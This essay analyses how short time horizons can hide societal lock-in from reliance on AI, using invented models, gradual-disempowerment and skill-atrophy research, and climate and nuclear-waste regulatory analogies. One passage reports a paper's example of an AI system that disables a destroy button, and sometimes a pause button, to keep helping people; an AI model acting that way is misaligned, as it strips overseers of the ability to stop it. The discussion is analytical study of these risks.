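Jedlička also accepts that a suppressed uprising may strengthen those in power, delay change for decades or fix a society's path permanently, and he does not rule out disempowerment. His historical examples come from societies whose rulers still depended on workers and soldiers. They are good evidence that people will resist during the transition, but much weaker evidence that resistance would succeed once AI systems did the work and the fighting.

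### A decade that holds a century

Exit rates per calendar year become misleading if AI changes the pace of events. Finnveden and colleagues expect AI systems to think much faster than people. Wars and shifts in power arise largely from social processes and new technology, so they might also speed up, and a single year could then include a great deal of turmoil. In a forum summary of his essay, MacAskill gave a more than one in three chance that an intelligence explosion (a rapid, self-reinforcing improvement in AI) begins within ten years.

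Suppose that a society has a 1% chance of leaving its present state each year at today's pace of change, and that AI makes events ten times faster for a decade. That decade then holds a century's worth of change, and the society has a 37% chance of still being in the same state at the end. Suppose also that whoever holds power by then has reduced the society's annual chance of leaving its state to 0.001%. Their arrangement then has a 99% chance of lasting the next thousand years. An analyst who assumed 1% per calendar year throughout would have estimated a 90% chance of the state lasting the decade, instead of 37%, and a 0.004% chance of the later arrangement lasting the thousand years, instead of 99%.

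If decisions came ten times faster but elections still took place every four years, a government would face forty years' worth of decisions before voters could replace it. Children would still take about two decades to grow up, so they might inherit arrangements that they had no say in and that were already hard to change.

The turmoil would also give people in power a reason to slow change. Finnveden and colleagues argue that rulers who only wanted to keep their positions and avoid violence for the rest of their lives might have to make society much more stable than it would otherwise be. Once the surveillance and enforcement were in place, making the system last far longer could take little extra effort.

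If events did not slow down again, however, even a very low exit rate might not keep a society in the same state for long. Economist Robin Hanson's book *Age of Em*, which Finnveden and colleagues quote, describes emulated human minds that live through a thousand subjective years in one calendar year. If a society of such minds had a 0.001% chance of leaving its present state in each subjective year, its exit rate would be about 1% per calendar year, and the state would last about a century on average.

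## What short-horizon measures report about lock-in

A society can move towards a state with almost no exits while it still appears to have more choice than ever. Whether an analyst would notice in time depends on the time horizon, the speed of the change, and how the measure treats exits that people could use but probably won't. We can examine these effects one at a time in a small invented model.

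### Staying open or relying on AI

Suppose a society must choose between two arrangements. If it stays open, it can reach any of 8 long-run outcomes, now or at any later date. If it hands most of its work and decisions to AI systems, it can reach 16, because AI makes more projects feasible, but it then has a 2% chance each year of entering a locked state, where it can reach only one outcome and which it can never leave.

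The chance that the society has not yet slid after $t$ years is $0.98^t$. The expected number of outcomes under reliance is therefore

$$16 \times 0.98^t + 1 \times (1 - 0.98^t) = 1 + 15 \times 0.98^t.$$

After five years, $0.98^t$ is 0.904, which gives an average of 14.6 outcomes. The last column of the table averages bits instead of outcomes. Sixteen outcomes equal 4 bits and one outcome equals 0 bits, so the average is $4 \times 0.98^t$. Staying open gives 8 outcomes, or 3 bits, in every row.

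| Horizon | Chance of not having slid | Expected outcomes under reliance | Average bits under reliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 90% | 14.6 | 3.6 |
| 10 years | 82% | 13.3 | 3.3 |
| 25 years | 60% | 10.1 | 2.4 |
| 50 years | 36% | 6.5 | 1.5 |
| 100 years | 13% | 3.0 | 0.5 |
| 300 years | 0.2% | 1.0 | 0.01 |

With a five-year horizon, reliance seems to nearly double the society's choice. With a horizon of a century, it leaves less than half as many outcomes as staying open. The order changes when $0.98^t$ falls to 7/15:

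$$t = \frac{\ln(7/15)}{\ln 0.98} \approx 38 \text{ years}.$$

When measured in bits, the order changes once $0.98^t$ falls to 3/4, at about year 14. Going from 8 outcomes to 16 adds only one bit, while dropping from 16 to 1 removes four, so averaging bits gives the drop more weight than averaging outcomes does. An analyst with a 25-year horizon would recommend reliance when counting outcomes but advise against it when counting bits.

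Here n-step empowerment also equals the average of bits, if the society picks its outcome at the start and a slide overrides any pick. The choice reaches the final state with probability $0.98^n$ and is otherwise lost, so the channel carries that fraction of 4 bits. A loose count of reachable states is much worse at detecting the danger. All 16 outcomes keep some chance of happening, so the count, including the locked state, is 17 at every horizon. If a state counts only when the society has at least an even chance of reaching it, all 16 outcomes count up to year 34 and none do from year 35.

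### Missed lock-ins and false alarms

The five-year result misses a real danger of lock-in because the danger is slow and most of it lies beyond the horizon. The horizon needed to reveal it depends on the chance of sliding. If that chance were 10% a year, expected outcomes under reliance would fall below 8 after about 7 years, compared with about 381 years at 0.2%.

Repeating the calculation every year wouldn't give any warning either. Until the society slides, its prospects for the next five years are the same as at the start, so it scores 14.6 every year before the slide and 1 afterwards.

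A short horizon can also cause the opposite error, making a temporary restriction look like lock-in. Suppose the society signs a treaty that limits it to one outcome for 50 years and then lets it reach any of 16. At horizons below 50 years, the treaty scores 1, the same as lock-in. At longer horizons it scores 16, twice the score of 8 for staying open. If the signatories instead had a 2% chance each year of ending the treaty for good, the expected number of reachable outcomes would pass 8 at about year 31.

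The treaty may not end on schedule. If the signatories renew it forever with probability $p$, the expected number of outcomes after year 50 is $16 - 15p$, which stays above 8 as long as $p$ is below 53%. Measured in bits, the expected value is $4 - 4p$, which stays above 3 bits (equivalent to 8 outcomes) as long as $p$ is below 25%.

### Choice that grows before it disappears

Reliance on AI is more likely to deepen gradually than to begin all at once. In the next table, each deeper stage doubles both the number of outcomes and the yearly chance of sliding. Each row assumes the society stays at that stage.

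| Outcomes before a slide | Chance of sliding per year | Expected outcomes, 5-year horizon | Expected outcomes, 100-year horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 2% | 14.6 | 3.0 |
| 32 | 4% | 26.3 | 1.5 |
| 64 | 8% | 42.5 | 1.0 |
| 128 | 16% | 54.1 | 1.0 |

On the five-year score, every further step looks like an improvement, even the last, which cuts the average time before a slide to about six years. An analyst who tracked only this score would see it rise almost until the society lost its choices. An analyst who tracked the five-year score in bits would get an earlier warning, because its values are 3.6, 4.1, 4.0 and 2.9, and so start to fall at the third stage.

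*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that the AI transition could follow this pattern. In its account, the economy, culture and the state serve people both because people steer them deliberately, for example by voting and choosing what to buy, and because these systems need people. Wages have made up about 60% of US output for over a century, and governments depend on citizens for taxes, soldiers and officials. If AI does this work instead, governments and companies have less reason to serve people, and people have less leverage to object.

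The loss could be hard to see because life might be improving at the same time. Kulveit and colleagues describe "relative disempowerment", in which people grow richer but make a shrinking share of the decisions. They compare this to many Indigenous cultures in North America, which have better means of making and sharing their art than ever before but are marginal within modern states. Elections might continue while AI systems draft the laws, advise the politicians and explain what the laws mean.

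In a simplified economic model, the share of tasks that machines can't do falls to zero in a fixed time. Wages rise at first, then collapse before automation is complete. Anyone who projected wages from the early years would get the direction wrong. The model shows that such a rise is possible, but the collapse depends on the assumption that machines eventually take over every task.

*Gradual Disempowerment* makes an argument about incentives and doesn't estimate the yearly chance of sliding into disempowerment. Its argument also means that an analyst would need to measure what citizens can jointly decide, because that could fall even while what individuals can buy or do kept rising.

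### Exits that nobody uses

Now suppose that people in the locked state keep the legal right to switch the AI systems off, and that using it would make all 16 outcomes available again within a year. Each year, there is only a 0.1% chance that they use it. The table shows the expected number of outcomes under reliance.

| Horizon | If people always use the exit at once | As people behave | With no exit |
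|---|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 15.7 | 14.6 | 14.6 |
| 25 years | 15.7 | 10.1 | 10.1 |
| 100 years | 15.7 | 3.4 | 3.0 |
| 300 years | 15.7 | 1.7 | 1.0 |

A longer horizon does not change the values in the column calculated on the assumption that people always leave, so an analyst who used them would miss the lock-in at 300 years as well as at 5.

Most of the measures in the earlier sections make a similar assumption. Reachability and POWER assume the best policy, and empowerment assumes the most informative way of choosing actions. Attainable utility, a measure of side effects that *Low-impact agency* (Naiff and Goel, 2023) reviews, also assumes the best policy, because it scores a state by how well the agent could do there, at its best, on each of several rewards.

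A robot can carry out its own best plan, but a society often can't coordinate well enough to do so.

Asking what people would do if they wanted to leave is more informative than looking only at what they do, because people who are content may never use an exit that works.

| Society | Score for the best policy | Score for what people would do if they wanted to leave | Score for what people do |
|---|---|---|---|
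| Content, with a working exit | Open | Open | Locked |
| Discontented, but unable to coordinate | Open | Locked | Locked |
| No exit | Locked | Locked | Locked |

The metric in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* follows the middle approach, because it scores each possible goal by how likely people would be to attain it, given a model of how they behave when they have that goal. In one example, an AI system decides how many options to offer a person who sometimes picks the wrong one. A system maximizing the person's empowerment would offer as many as possible, while one maximizing this metric would offer about $(e^{\beta}-1)/(\zeta-1)$, where $\beta$ describes how reliably the person chooses and $\zeta$ is the power to which the metric raises each capability. With $\beta = 2$ and $\zeta = 2$, that is about six options.

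Another of the paper's examples suggests that relying on an AI system can cost people the ability to stop it. The system in the example aims to preserve human power, and it controls whether people can use a pause button and a destroy button. It usually keeps the pause button working but disables the destroy button, because destroying the system would permanently take away the power people gain from its help. If people depend on it too heavily, it may disable the pause button too. The paper suggests training such a system to assume that it might fail or turn against people, so that it has a reason to reduce their dependence.

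These behavioral scores are only as accurate as the model of behavior they use. If people have never tried to switch off an AI system, their past behavior provides little evidence of what they would do in an emergency. If the model understates their resolve, the scores will falsely indicate lock-in.

### Skills that people stop practicing

An exit may also stop working because people forget how to manage without AI. Park, Kim and Han (2026), in *The enrichment paradox*, model this with human capability $H$ and the share of tasks that people delegate, $D$, both between 0 and 1:

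$$\frac{dH}{dt} = \alpha(H+\varepsilon)(1-H)(1-D) - \beta H D.$$

The first term is learning, which requires practice and works better for people who already have some skill, and the second is forgetting. The constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ set the speeds of learning and forgetting, and $\varepsilon$, normally 0.01, lets people relearn slowly from almost nothing. In a second equation, delegation grows as long as AI capability $K$ exceeds human capability, and grows faster when other people delegate too.

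Park and colleagues simulated 100 people over 200 steps, repeating each simulation 50 times. Human capability stayed above 0.80 when $K$ was below 0.80. It fell to 0.59 at a $K$ of 0.85, to 0.16 at 0.90 and to 0.05 at 0.95. They place a threshold near 0.85, and the threshold stayed between 0.82 and 0.92 when they varied the other settings. To estimate $K$ for real systems, they compared AI scores with expert scores on four professional tests. The average estimate was 0.86 for GPT-4 in March 2023 and 0.96 for GPT-4.1 in April 2025. They treat these figures as upper bounds because tests can overstate competence at real work.

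If the threshold is real, AI systems may have crossed it years ago without any visible drop in what people achieve with AI. In one experiment the paper cites, students who had used GPT-4 freely scored 17% lower than other students on an exam taken without it. A version that gave hints instead of answers caused no such loss. Measures of assisted performance can therefore improve while people become less able to go back to working without AI.

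The evidence for forgetting is stronger than the evidence for a threshold. The paper fits the forgetting rate separately in four fields, but with only one observation per field, so the equation is certain to match. A larger test fits mathematics scores from 15 countries, with internet use as a proxy for delegation. The fit is close, but many other things changed in schools as internet use spread. Park and colleagues call the threshold a hypothesis derived from the model, not an established fact.

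They also argue that recovery is far slower than loss, and that a society which delegated for a decade would need centuries of practice to recover. Their equation gives weaker support for this than they suggest. If delegation stops completely, capability climbs from zero to one half in

$$\frac{1}{\alpha(1+\varepsilon)}\ln\frac{0.5+\varepsilon}{0.5\,\varepsilon} \approx \frac{4.6}{\alpha}.$$

Recovery time depends on $\varepsilon$ mainly through its logarithm, so even a very small value does not make recovery extremely slow. In the paper's own test, raising $\varepsilon$ 25-fold shortened recovery only 2.8-fold. In the fit to school scores, $\alpha$ is 0.013 and $\beta$ is 0.004. If those are yearly rates, recovering from zero to one half would take about 350 years, but ten years of complete delegation would remove only about 4% of the skill. The claim about a decade requires fast forgetting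 and slow relearning of the same skill, and the paper does not measure both in any one case.

People in this model stay trapped mostly because of their own behavior. They never delegate less while AI is more capable than they are, so they never begin the practice that would restore their skills. A measure that assumed people followed the best policy would count this recovery as possible.

Regular practice helps in the simulations, though less than the paper's summary suggests. With $K$ at 0.90, requiring people to do 20% of tasks without AI raises capability from 0.16 to 0.31. This is a 92% increase, but capability is still less than a third of its full level. Requiring 40% raises it to 0.53.

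### Beliefs that feed on themselves

People might also keep a working exit but stop believing they should use it. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) studies a feedback loop in which a language model learns from its users' opinions, and users then treat the model's answers as independent evidence. The paper uses "lock-in" to mean that a belief becomes permanently entrenched, which is narrower than a loss of long-run outcomes.

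In one mathematical model, an AI adviser and $N-1$ people estimate an unknown quantity. The AI gives each person's opinion a weight $\lambda_1$, and each person gives the AI's opinion a weight $\lambda_2$. When an opinion passes from the people to the AI and back, its weight is multiplied by $(N-1)\lambda_1\lambda_2$. If this number is above 1, old opinions gain weight faster than new evidence arrives, and the group becomes certain of a wrong answer. With 100 people, this happens even if both weights are only slightly above 0.1.

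A small excess can be hard to notice at first. With a multiplier of 1.1, the weight of an early error grows by only 10% in one round trip, but after 50 it is 117 times the original. If trust then falls and the multiplier drops to 0.9, the weight returns to its starting value in about 45 round trips. The wrong belief is permanent only because the model holds trust fixed, so whether it would last in practice depends on whether people who have become very confident would ever start to doubt the adviser.

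Qiu and colleagues then used a small language model to simulate 100 people and an adviser discussing four topics from an internet debating forum. On every topic, opinions became less varied and then settled near one end of the scale. But the simulated people received no new evidence about the topics and were instructed how much to trust the adviser, both of which make convergence more likely.

The study also includes a year of real users' chatbot records, with 837,989 conversations from 167,062 people. The variety of moral, political and religious ideas in users' messages fell over time among GPT-4 users but rose among GPT-3.5 users. On the main measure, the trend turned downward at all three version changes that could be tested, although one result was ambiguous on other measures. Among the most active users, all six versions of the analysis pointed to a loss of variety after updates, but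 only two were statistically significant. This is early evidence that model updates might narrow what people discuss. A year of records can't show whether the effect would last, and Qiu and colleagues say they don't yet know what caused the drops.

### When the direction of the error is certain

The assumption that a society will follow the best policy can raise its score but never lower it. This error doesn't always favor reliance when societies are compared, because a society that stays open may also have unused options.

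A short-horizon score is too high if outcomes can only disappear after the horizon, and too low if restrictions can only expire and new options can only open. When outcomes are both lost and gained, the direction of the error depends on the rates of loss and gain.

In the reliance model, the main question is how often societies leave the locked state. If they leave at rate $b$ a year and slide at 2%, the expected number of outcomes eventually settles at

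$$1 + 15 \times \frac{b}{b + 0.02}.$$

This is above 8 if $b$ is above 1.75% a year, or an average stay of less than 57 years. Reliance then scores higher at every horizon, so the five-year ranking is correct. If the scores are measured in bits, $b$ would have to be above 6% a year for the same result.

The alternative to reliance, an open society, may carry risks too. If it had a 1% chance each year of sliding into a locked state of its own, it would overtake reliance at year 75 instead of year 38. With a 2% chance, reliance would stay ahead at every horizon. Kulveit and colleagues argue that AI adoption is dangerous, but also that countries that keep people in charge of defense and the economy may lose ground to those that hand more power to AI. Refusing AI while other countries adopt it may therefore not be safe either.

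Reliance could also open valuable options later. Suppose that, from year 100, a society that had not slid could reach 1,000 outcomes that only AI makes possible. The expected number of outcomes under reliance at year 100 would then be about 133 instead of 3, and it would stay above the 8 available from staying open until about year 246. But the average at year 100 would be 1.3 bits, against 3 for staying open. Counting outcomes would therefore favor reliance for its small chance of a very wide future, while averaging bits would favor staying open.

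The AI transition arguably meets the conditions for a missed lock-in, because its benefits arrive early while the loss of influence builds up slowly and is hard to reverse. *Gradual Disempowerment* describes how this could happen across a whole society, and *The enrichment paradox* describes how it could happen to skills. If AI also lets a dominant institution suppress the usual causes of change, $b$ could be close to zero. A short horizon would then be biased towards reliance, and a slower loss of influence would make the bias larger.

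A slide might also happen quickly. If AI made events happen ten times faster, expected outcomes under reliance would already fall to 6.5 at a five-year horizon, so even a short-horizon measure would rank staying open first. But an analyst who waited for the next annual calculation might still be too late.

Jedlička gives reasons to doubt that the conditions hold everywhere. He expects the European Union, China and the United States to adopt AI at different speeds and under different rules, so the transition may split into several paths, some of which reverse. Skilled professionals whose jobs are at risk may also be better able to organize than displaced workers were in the past. But he also imagines a bloc of "AI-loyalists" who would defend AI because their livelihoods depend on it.

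If regions develop differently, a global lock-in is delayed but not necessarily prevented. If three regions each have an independent 2% chance per year of becoming locked in, the chance that all three are locked in after a century is 65%, compared with 87% for a single region. After 300 years, the chance for all three is over 99%. Differences between regions change the long-run result only if regions that are still free help the others get out, or if people inside the locked-in regions force a way out often enough.

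Jedlička expects fear of AI to provoke upheavals, which could also raise the exit rate. Estimates of $b$ from present behavior would not include these upheavals, so a behavioral measure could be too pessimistic about a society even when a best-policy measure is too optimistic about it.

The evidence that a lock-in could be missed is stronger than the evidence for any estimate of how likely that is. None of these studies measures how fast a whole society slides into lock-in or how often it escapes, and the direction of the horizon error depends on both.

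## Ways to choose and report a horizon

An analyst has to pick a horizon even without knowing how fast a society slides into lock-in or how often societies escape it. Several rules are workable, and each fails in predictable ways. Regulators of greenhouse gases and nuclear waste have faced the same kind of choice, and people still dispute their decisions.

### Matching the horizon to the slowest process

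One rule is to list every process that could close or reopen the options at stake, estimate how long each takes, and set the horizon to the longest of these times. For the two societies that swapped ranks twice, the longest is the 200 years Society B needs to open its late outcomes. At that horizon, Society B ranks above Society A.

Some processes have a yearly probability of occurring instead of a fixed duration, so no finite horizon covers every case. The analyst could choose a horizon that covers 90% of cases. If a society has a 2% chance each year of entering lock-in, that horizon is $\ln 0.1/\ln 0.98$, or about 114 years. At 10% a year it is about 22 years, and at 0.2% it is about 1,150. An analyst who doesn't know which rate is right therefore can't tell which of these horizons to use.

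One very slow process can make the horizon too long to be useful for anything else. If a locked-in society has a 0.1% chance each year of getting out, the horizon must be about 2,300 years to cover 90% of escapes. At that horizon, a restriction that lasts three generations would not change the score. Including settlement of the Virgo cluster among the options would require a horizon of at least 50 million years. Giving each option its own horizon avoids this problem, but it leaves the analyst with several scores and no rule for combining them. Neither method accounts for processes that nobody has thought of.

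### Curves and crossing points

An analyst can report the scores at several horizons instead of choosing one. Horizons that grow by a constant factor, such as 5, 50 and 500 years, are better for this than evenly spaced ones. B leads by 2 bits to 0 at 5 years, A leads by 3 to 2 at 50 years, and B leads by 6 to 3 at 500 years. An analyst who earlier tried horizons of 25, 50, 100 and 150 years found A ahead at all four.

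Reporting three horizons can still miss a lead that begins and ends between two of them. If A's outcomes opened in year 60 instead of year 20, B would lead at 5, 50 and 500 years, although A would be ahead from year 60 to year 199. The analyst should therefore also report the horizons at which the ranking changes. For the original A and B, one sentence is enough: B ranks higher below 20 years, A from 20 to 199 years, and B again from 200 years on.

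A curve lets readers pick whichever horizon suits them. Something like this has happened in climate policy. Oeko-Institut's *Metrics for methane emissions* explains that governments need a common scale to compare measures that target different gases. The usual scale is the global warming potential, which is the heating that a tonne of a gas causes over a chosen period, divided by the heating from a tonne of carbon dioxide over the same period.

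The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the United Nations body that assesses climate research, publishes global warming potentials for three horizons. In its *Tables of greenhouse gas lifetimes, radiative efficiencies and metrics* (2021), a tonne of methane counts for 81.2 times as much as a tonne of carbon dioxide over 20 years, 27.9 times as much over 100 years and 7.95 times as much over 500. The ratio falls because methane breaks down fairly quickly, while much of the carbon dioxide stays in the air for centuries and keeps trapping heat. If a government can afford to prevent either 1 tonne of methane or 50 tonnes of carbon dioxide, preventing the methane ranks first at 20 years and preventing the carbon dioxide ranks first at 100 and 500, so the ranking reverses somewhere between 20 and 100 years.

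Most climate policy uses the 100-year value, but there is no physical reason to prefer a century. The IPCC introduced the three horizons in 1990 as candidates for discussion and attached no special significance to any of them. New York's 2019 climate law uses the 20-year value, which gives a methane leak almost three times the weight it has under the 100-year value.

The 100-year value also errs in both directions. The farming news site Agriland quotes the IPCC's finding that, over 20 years, it overstates the effect of constant methane emissions on temperature by a factor of three to four, and understates the effect of a new source by a factor of four to five. So both a farmer with a herd of constant size and an opponent of a new gas field can object to it. Changing the horizon wouldn't satisfy both, because a single conversion factor ignores whether emissions are steady or new.

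### Agreement at every horizon

A stricter rule is to prefer one society to another only if it scores higher at every horizon, so that the verdict can't depend on which horizon is chosen. The invented map of six governments shows how often this rule can rank one society above another. The table gives the number of states each society can reach.

| Present state | 1 step | 2 steps | 3 steps or more |
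|---|---|---|---|
| Custom | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| Convention | 3 | 5 | 5 |
| Republic | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| Junta | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Dynasty or Party | 2 | 3 | 3 |

If a state must be ahead at every horizon to rank above another, only two of the 15 pairs can be ranked, with the Convention above both the Dynasty and the Party. If a state may tie at some horizons as long as it is never behind, 11 pairs can be ranked. The Dynasty and the Party tie at every horizon, and in the other three pairs each state is ahead at some horizons.

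The rule ranks 11 of the 15 pairs, but the crossing pairs, which it leaves unranked, include the decisions that matter most. It does not settle whether a society under Custom should call a Convention, or whether the delegates should then found a Republic or install a Junta. It ranks the Convention above both of those governments, so delegates who followed it would stay in session forever.

On other maps, the number of verdicts depends on how short-term and long-term scores are related. If they are unrelated, one society leads on both in half of all pairs, and adding an unrelated medium-term score lowers that to a quarter of pairs. If societies gain options early by giving up options later, as the argument about gradual disempowerment suggests, almost no pair will produce a verdict. An analyst can get more verdicts by leaving out the shortest horizons, but then has to defend that choice of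 horizons.

### Judging by the worst horizon

A cautious analyst might judge each society by the horizon at which it does worst, and prefer the one with the highest worst score. In the model of reliance on AI, staying open gives 8 outcomes at every horizon while reliance falls to about 1, so staying open ranks higher. But this method ranks the 50-year treaty equal to permanent lock-in, because both have a worst score of 1.

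The rule can also fail at what it seems designed to do. On the invented map, the reachable set never shrinks as the horizon grows, so the worst horizon is always the shortest. The cautious analyst therefore installs the Junta, as would delegates who looked only one step ahead.

Comparing shortfalls fixes this case. At each horizon, the analyst calculates how far each society falls behind the better one, then prefers the society whose largest shortfall is smaller. The Republic is never more than one state behind, while the Junta ends up two behind, so the analyst prefers the Republic. But the result can depend on the unit. Measured in outcomes, staying open falls short of reliance by up to 7.7 at a horizon of a year or more, and reliance eventually falls short by 7, so reliance wins narrowly. Measured in bits, staying open falls short by up to 0.9 and reliance by up to 3, so staying open wins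 easily.

American regulators have fought over a worst-horizon rule for nuclear waste. In 2001 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) set a radiation limit for a planned repository under Yucca Mountain in Nevada. The Department of Energy, which was to build the repository, had to show that for 10,000 years someone living nearby could expect to receive no more than 15 millirem a year from it.

In *Nuclear Energy Institute, Inc. v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2004), the federal appeals court for the D.C. Circuit reviewed EPA's reasons for choosing a 10,000-year horizon. EPA already used 10,000 years for other long-lived hazardous materials and in its general rules for nuclear waste, and many foreign programs used it too. EPA also argued that regulating until the time of peak dose could be unprecedented and would draw attention away from things people can control, such as repository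 design, and it considered projections of human exposure over longer periods too uncertain. The Department of Energy agreed and called a much longer period "unprecedented, unworkable, and probably unimplementable".

The National Academy of Sciences had already advised against a 10,000-year limit. In 1995 it found that radiation risks might not peak until tens or hundreds of thousands of years after disposal, or even later. It recommended testing the repository at the time of greatest risk, provided the geology was still stable enough to model. At Yucca Mountain that meant about a million years. A worst-horizon rule suits radiation better than it suits options. For radiation, the analyst is looking for a peak in harm, whereas a low score for options at a short horizon may only mean that valuable outcomes take longer to reach.

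Nevada and several environmental groups sued, and the court struck down the 10,000-year period on narrow grounds. Congress had required a standard "based upon and consistent with" the Academy's findings, but EPA had rejected them outright. The judges added that the case might have been very different if EPA had started from the peak dose and adjusted for policy concerns that the Academy hadn't considered.

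Both sides claimed scientific support. In *Victory in Yucca Mountain Lawsuit*, Claybrook (2004), speaking for Public Citizen, one of the groups that sued, called the ruling a victory for "science over politics". The Department of Energy (2004) replied that the court had not questioned the scientific validity of EPA's standards. The department was right about the ruling, but the Academy had found no scientific basis for the time limit.

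### Measures that need no finite horizon

Viability theory, developed by the mathematician Jean-Pierre Aubin, avoids the choice of a horizon because it identifies what a society can keep up for ever. It starts from a set of acceptable states and defines the viability kernel as the states from which at least one course of action keeps the society in that set indefinitely. *Collective management of environmental commons with multiple usages* (2021) restates his main result that a society inside the kernel can always stay there, and that one outside it will leave the acceptable set in finite time whatever it does.

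For example, suppose a society has ten essential services, and its situation is acceptable as long as at most six depend on AI. Each decade, AI takes over one more service if three or fewer already depend on it, and two more if four or more do. People can win back at most one service per decade. They can therefore keep the number at three, but once it reaches four, it rises by at least one every decade whatever they do.

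An analyst can find the kernel by removing the states that leave the acceptable set as the horizon grows. In this example, a society with six dependent services leaves within 10 years, one with five within 20, and one with four within 30. The states with zero to three dependent services remain, and a further decade removes none of them. *Ecosystem Viable Yields* (2011) defines a kernel for each finite horizon. These kernels can only shrink as the horizon grows, and once they stop changing, they equal the kernel for an unlimited horizon. Here they stop changing at 30 years. A 20-year horizon would have classed a society with four dependent services as safe.

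The kernel groups together societies that are safe by default and societies that have to keep working to stay safe. Heitzig, Kittel and colleagues (2016), in *Topology of sustainable management of dynamical systems with desirable states*, separate the two by distinguishing the course a system follows if nobody intervenes from the courses people can steer it onto. This divides the states from which a society can stay acceptable into four regions.

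| Region | How the society can stay acceptable | Way to a shelter |
|---|---|---|
| Shelter | Without any effort | Already there |
| Glade | With effort | Through acceptable states |
| Lake | With effort | Only through unacceptable states |
| Backwater | With effort, for ever | None |

Outside these regions, some societies can still recover permanently after an unacceptable period. In an eddy, a society can return to acceptable states repeatedly but never stay in them. In an abyss, it can't avoid eventually falling into a trench, from which it can never reach an acceptable state again. The society with ten services has no shelter, because without effort its dependence always grows. States with zero to three dependent services are a backwater, four to six are an abyss, and seven or more are a trench. Heitzig and colleagues give a similar example of a backwater, a "machine world" in which humanity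 controls nature in every detail but has changed ecosystems so much that it can never stop managing them.

The regions show choices that a single score would hide. A society in a lake can either keep its situation acceptable by constant effort or accept a bad period to reach lasting safety. The paper's example is a rapid change to a carbon-free economy that makes poorer countries worse off for a time. In another dilemma, the society must choose between a more desirable state and one from which it can reach more of the map. Both choices depend on what people value as well as on the topology.

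*Operationalization of Topology of Sustainable Management to Estimate Qualitatively Different Regions* (Kittel, Koch and colleagues, 2017) applies the classification to a simple model of climate and the economy. A state is acceptable if excess carbon in the atmosphere stays below 345 billion tonnes and yearly world output stays above $40 trillion. The shelter consists of states in which renewable energy has become so cheap that fossil fuels fall out of use without further policy. In the backwater, people can keep carbon within the limit by restraining growth, but even the strongest energy policy in the model can't make renewables competitive. In both regions the state can stay acceptable over any horizon, so a test of acceptability alone would rate them equally.

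Kittel and colleagues compute the regions on a grid, removing points much as in the example of the ten services. Their approximation of the kernel generally includes some states that don't belong to it, which makes a society look safer than it is. A finer grid reduces the error but requires more computation.

None of these measures depends on how long things take. Kittel and colleagues use this to rescale time so that fast and slow processes in their model run at about the same speed, which leaves the regions unchanged. A lake that takes five years to cross therefore counts the same as one that takes five centuries, although in the second case whole generations would live and die in unacceptable conditions. Similarly, societies with four, five and six dependent services are all in the abyss, but one has 30 years left and another only 10.

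Taken literally, "for ever" is also too strict. If each year carries even a small fixed chance of an unpreventable catastrophe, the chance of avoiding one for ever is zero, so no state would be certain to stay acceptable. An analyst could instead require a 90% chance of staying acceptable for a century, but that brings back a finite horizon. A better option is to keep the classification and report beside it how long until the society leaves the acceptable set and how long it would take to reach a shelter. Kittel and colleagues mention extensions of their algorithm that calculate the shortest time to a target.

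### When the horizon outruns the model

Beyond some horizon, a score mostly reflects the analyst's assumptions. The next table shows this for reliance on AI, with the chance of entering lock-in fixed at 2% a year. Each row assumes a different exit rate from lock-in and gives the expected number of outcomes. Staying open gives 8 outcomes in every case.

| Exit rate per year | 5-year horizon | 50-year horizon | 500-year horizon |
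|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 14.6 | 6.5 | 1.1 |
| 0.1% | 14.6 | 6.7 | 1.7 |
| 1% | 14.6 | 8.2 | 6.0 |
| 5% | 14.7 | 11.8 | 11.7 |

The exit rate barely affects the result at five years but determines nearly all of it at 500. An analyst who reported only "1.7 outcomes" at 500 years would in effect be reporting a guess about the exit rate. Reporting the range from 1.1 to 11.7 shows how much the result depends on that guess.

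The range covers only the transitions in the model. Suppose there is also a 0.5% chance each year of an event that the model leaves out and that makes its map obsolete. The map then has a 98% chance of still applying after 5 years, 78% after 50 and 8% after 500. The chance falls to 50% after about 138 years, or after 69 years if the annual risk is 1% and 693 years if it is 0.1%. Nobody can measure the rate of events that nobody has imagined, so the rate also needs a range.

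The Academy's advice on Yucca Mountain gives an independent estimate of the limit. The Academy judged that the behavior of the rock was predictable for about a million years, but that nobody could extrapolate human activity with reasonable confidence for more than decades, or a few hundred years at most. EPA therefore told the Department of Energy to vary the geology and climate in its projections but hold society, human biology and technology constant. That is a defensible way to test a repository, but it won't work for measuring a society's options, because changes in society are what the analyst is trying to measure.

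The reliance model is reliable up to 37 years, since reliance scores higher until then at every exit rate in the table. Most of the danger comes later, so stopping there because of uncertainty would leave it out, just as EPA's first cut-off for Yucca Mountain was likely to leave out the peak dose.

After losing in court, EPA set different limits for different periods. EPA's *Public Health and Environmental Radiation Protection Standards for Yucca Mountain, Nevada* (2008) kept the limit of 15 millirem a year for the first 10,000 years and added a limit of 100 millirem a year from 10,000 to one million years. EPA had first proposed 350 millirem for the later period, and most commenters on that figure opposed it as unsafe and unfair to future generations. Some also said uncertainty was no reason to relax the limit, while others thought no million-year standard could be justified.

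EPA argued that projections so far ahead can't support as strict a test, and that international bodies already accepted 100 millirem as a safe yearly limit for the public. The first point is a reasonable argument for a less strict test, but uncertainty about a dose doesn't make it less harmful. EPA also reported that other countries typically apply numerical limits only up to a certain time and treat later projections as qualitative evidence.

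An analyst of lock-in can split the report in the same way, without relaxing any standard, by giving numbers for horizons where the model supports them and conditions for longer ones. For the reliance model, the report could be three sentences long. Reliance scores higher at every horizon up to 37 years, for any exit rate between 0.01% and 5% a year. At 50 years it scores between 6.5 and 11.8, against 8 for staying open. At 500 years it scores higher only if a locked-in society has more than a 1.75% chance of getting out each year.
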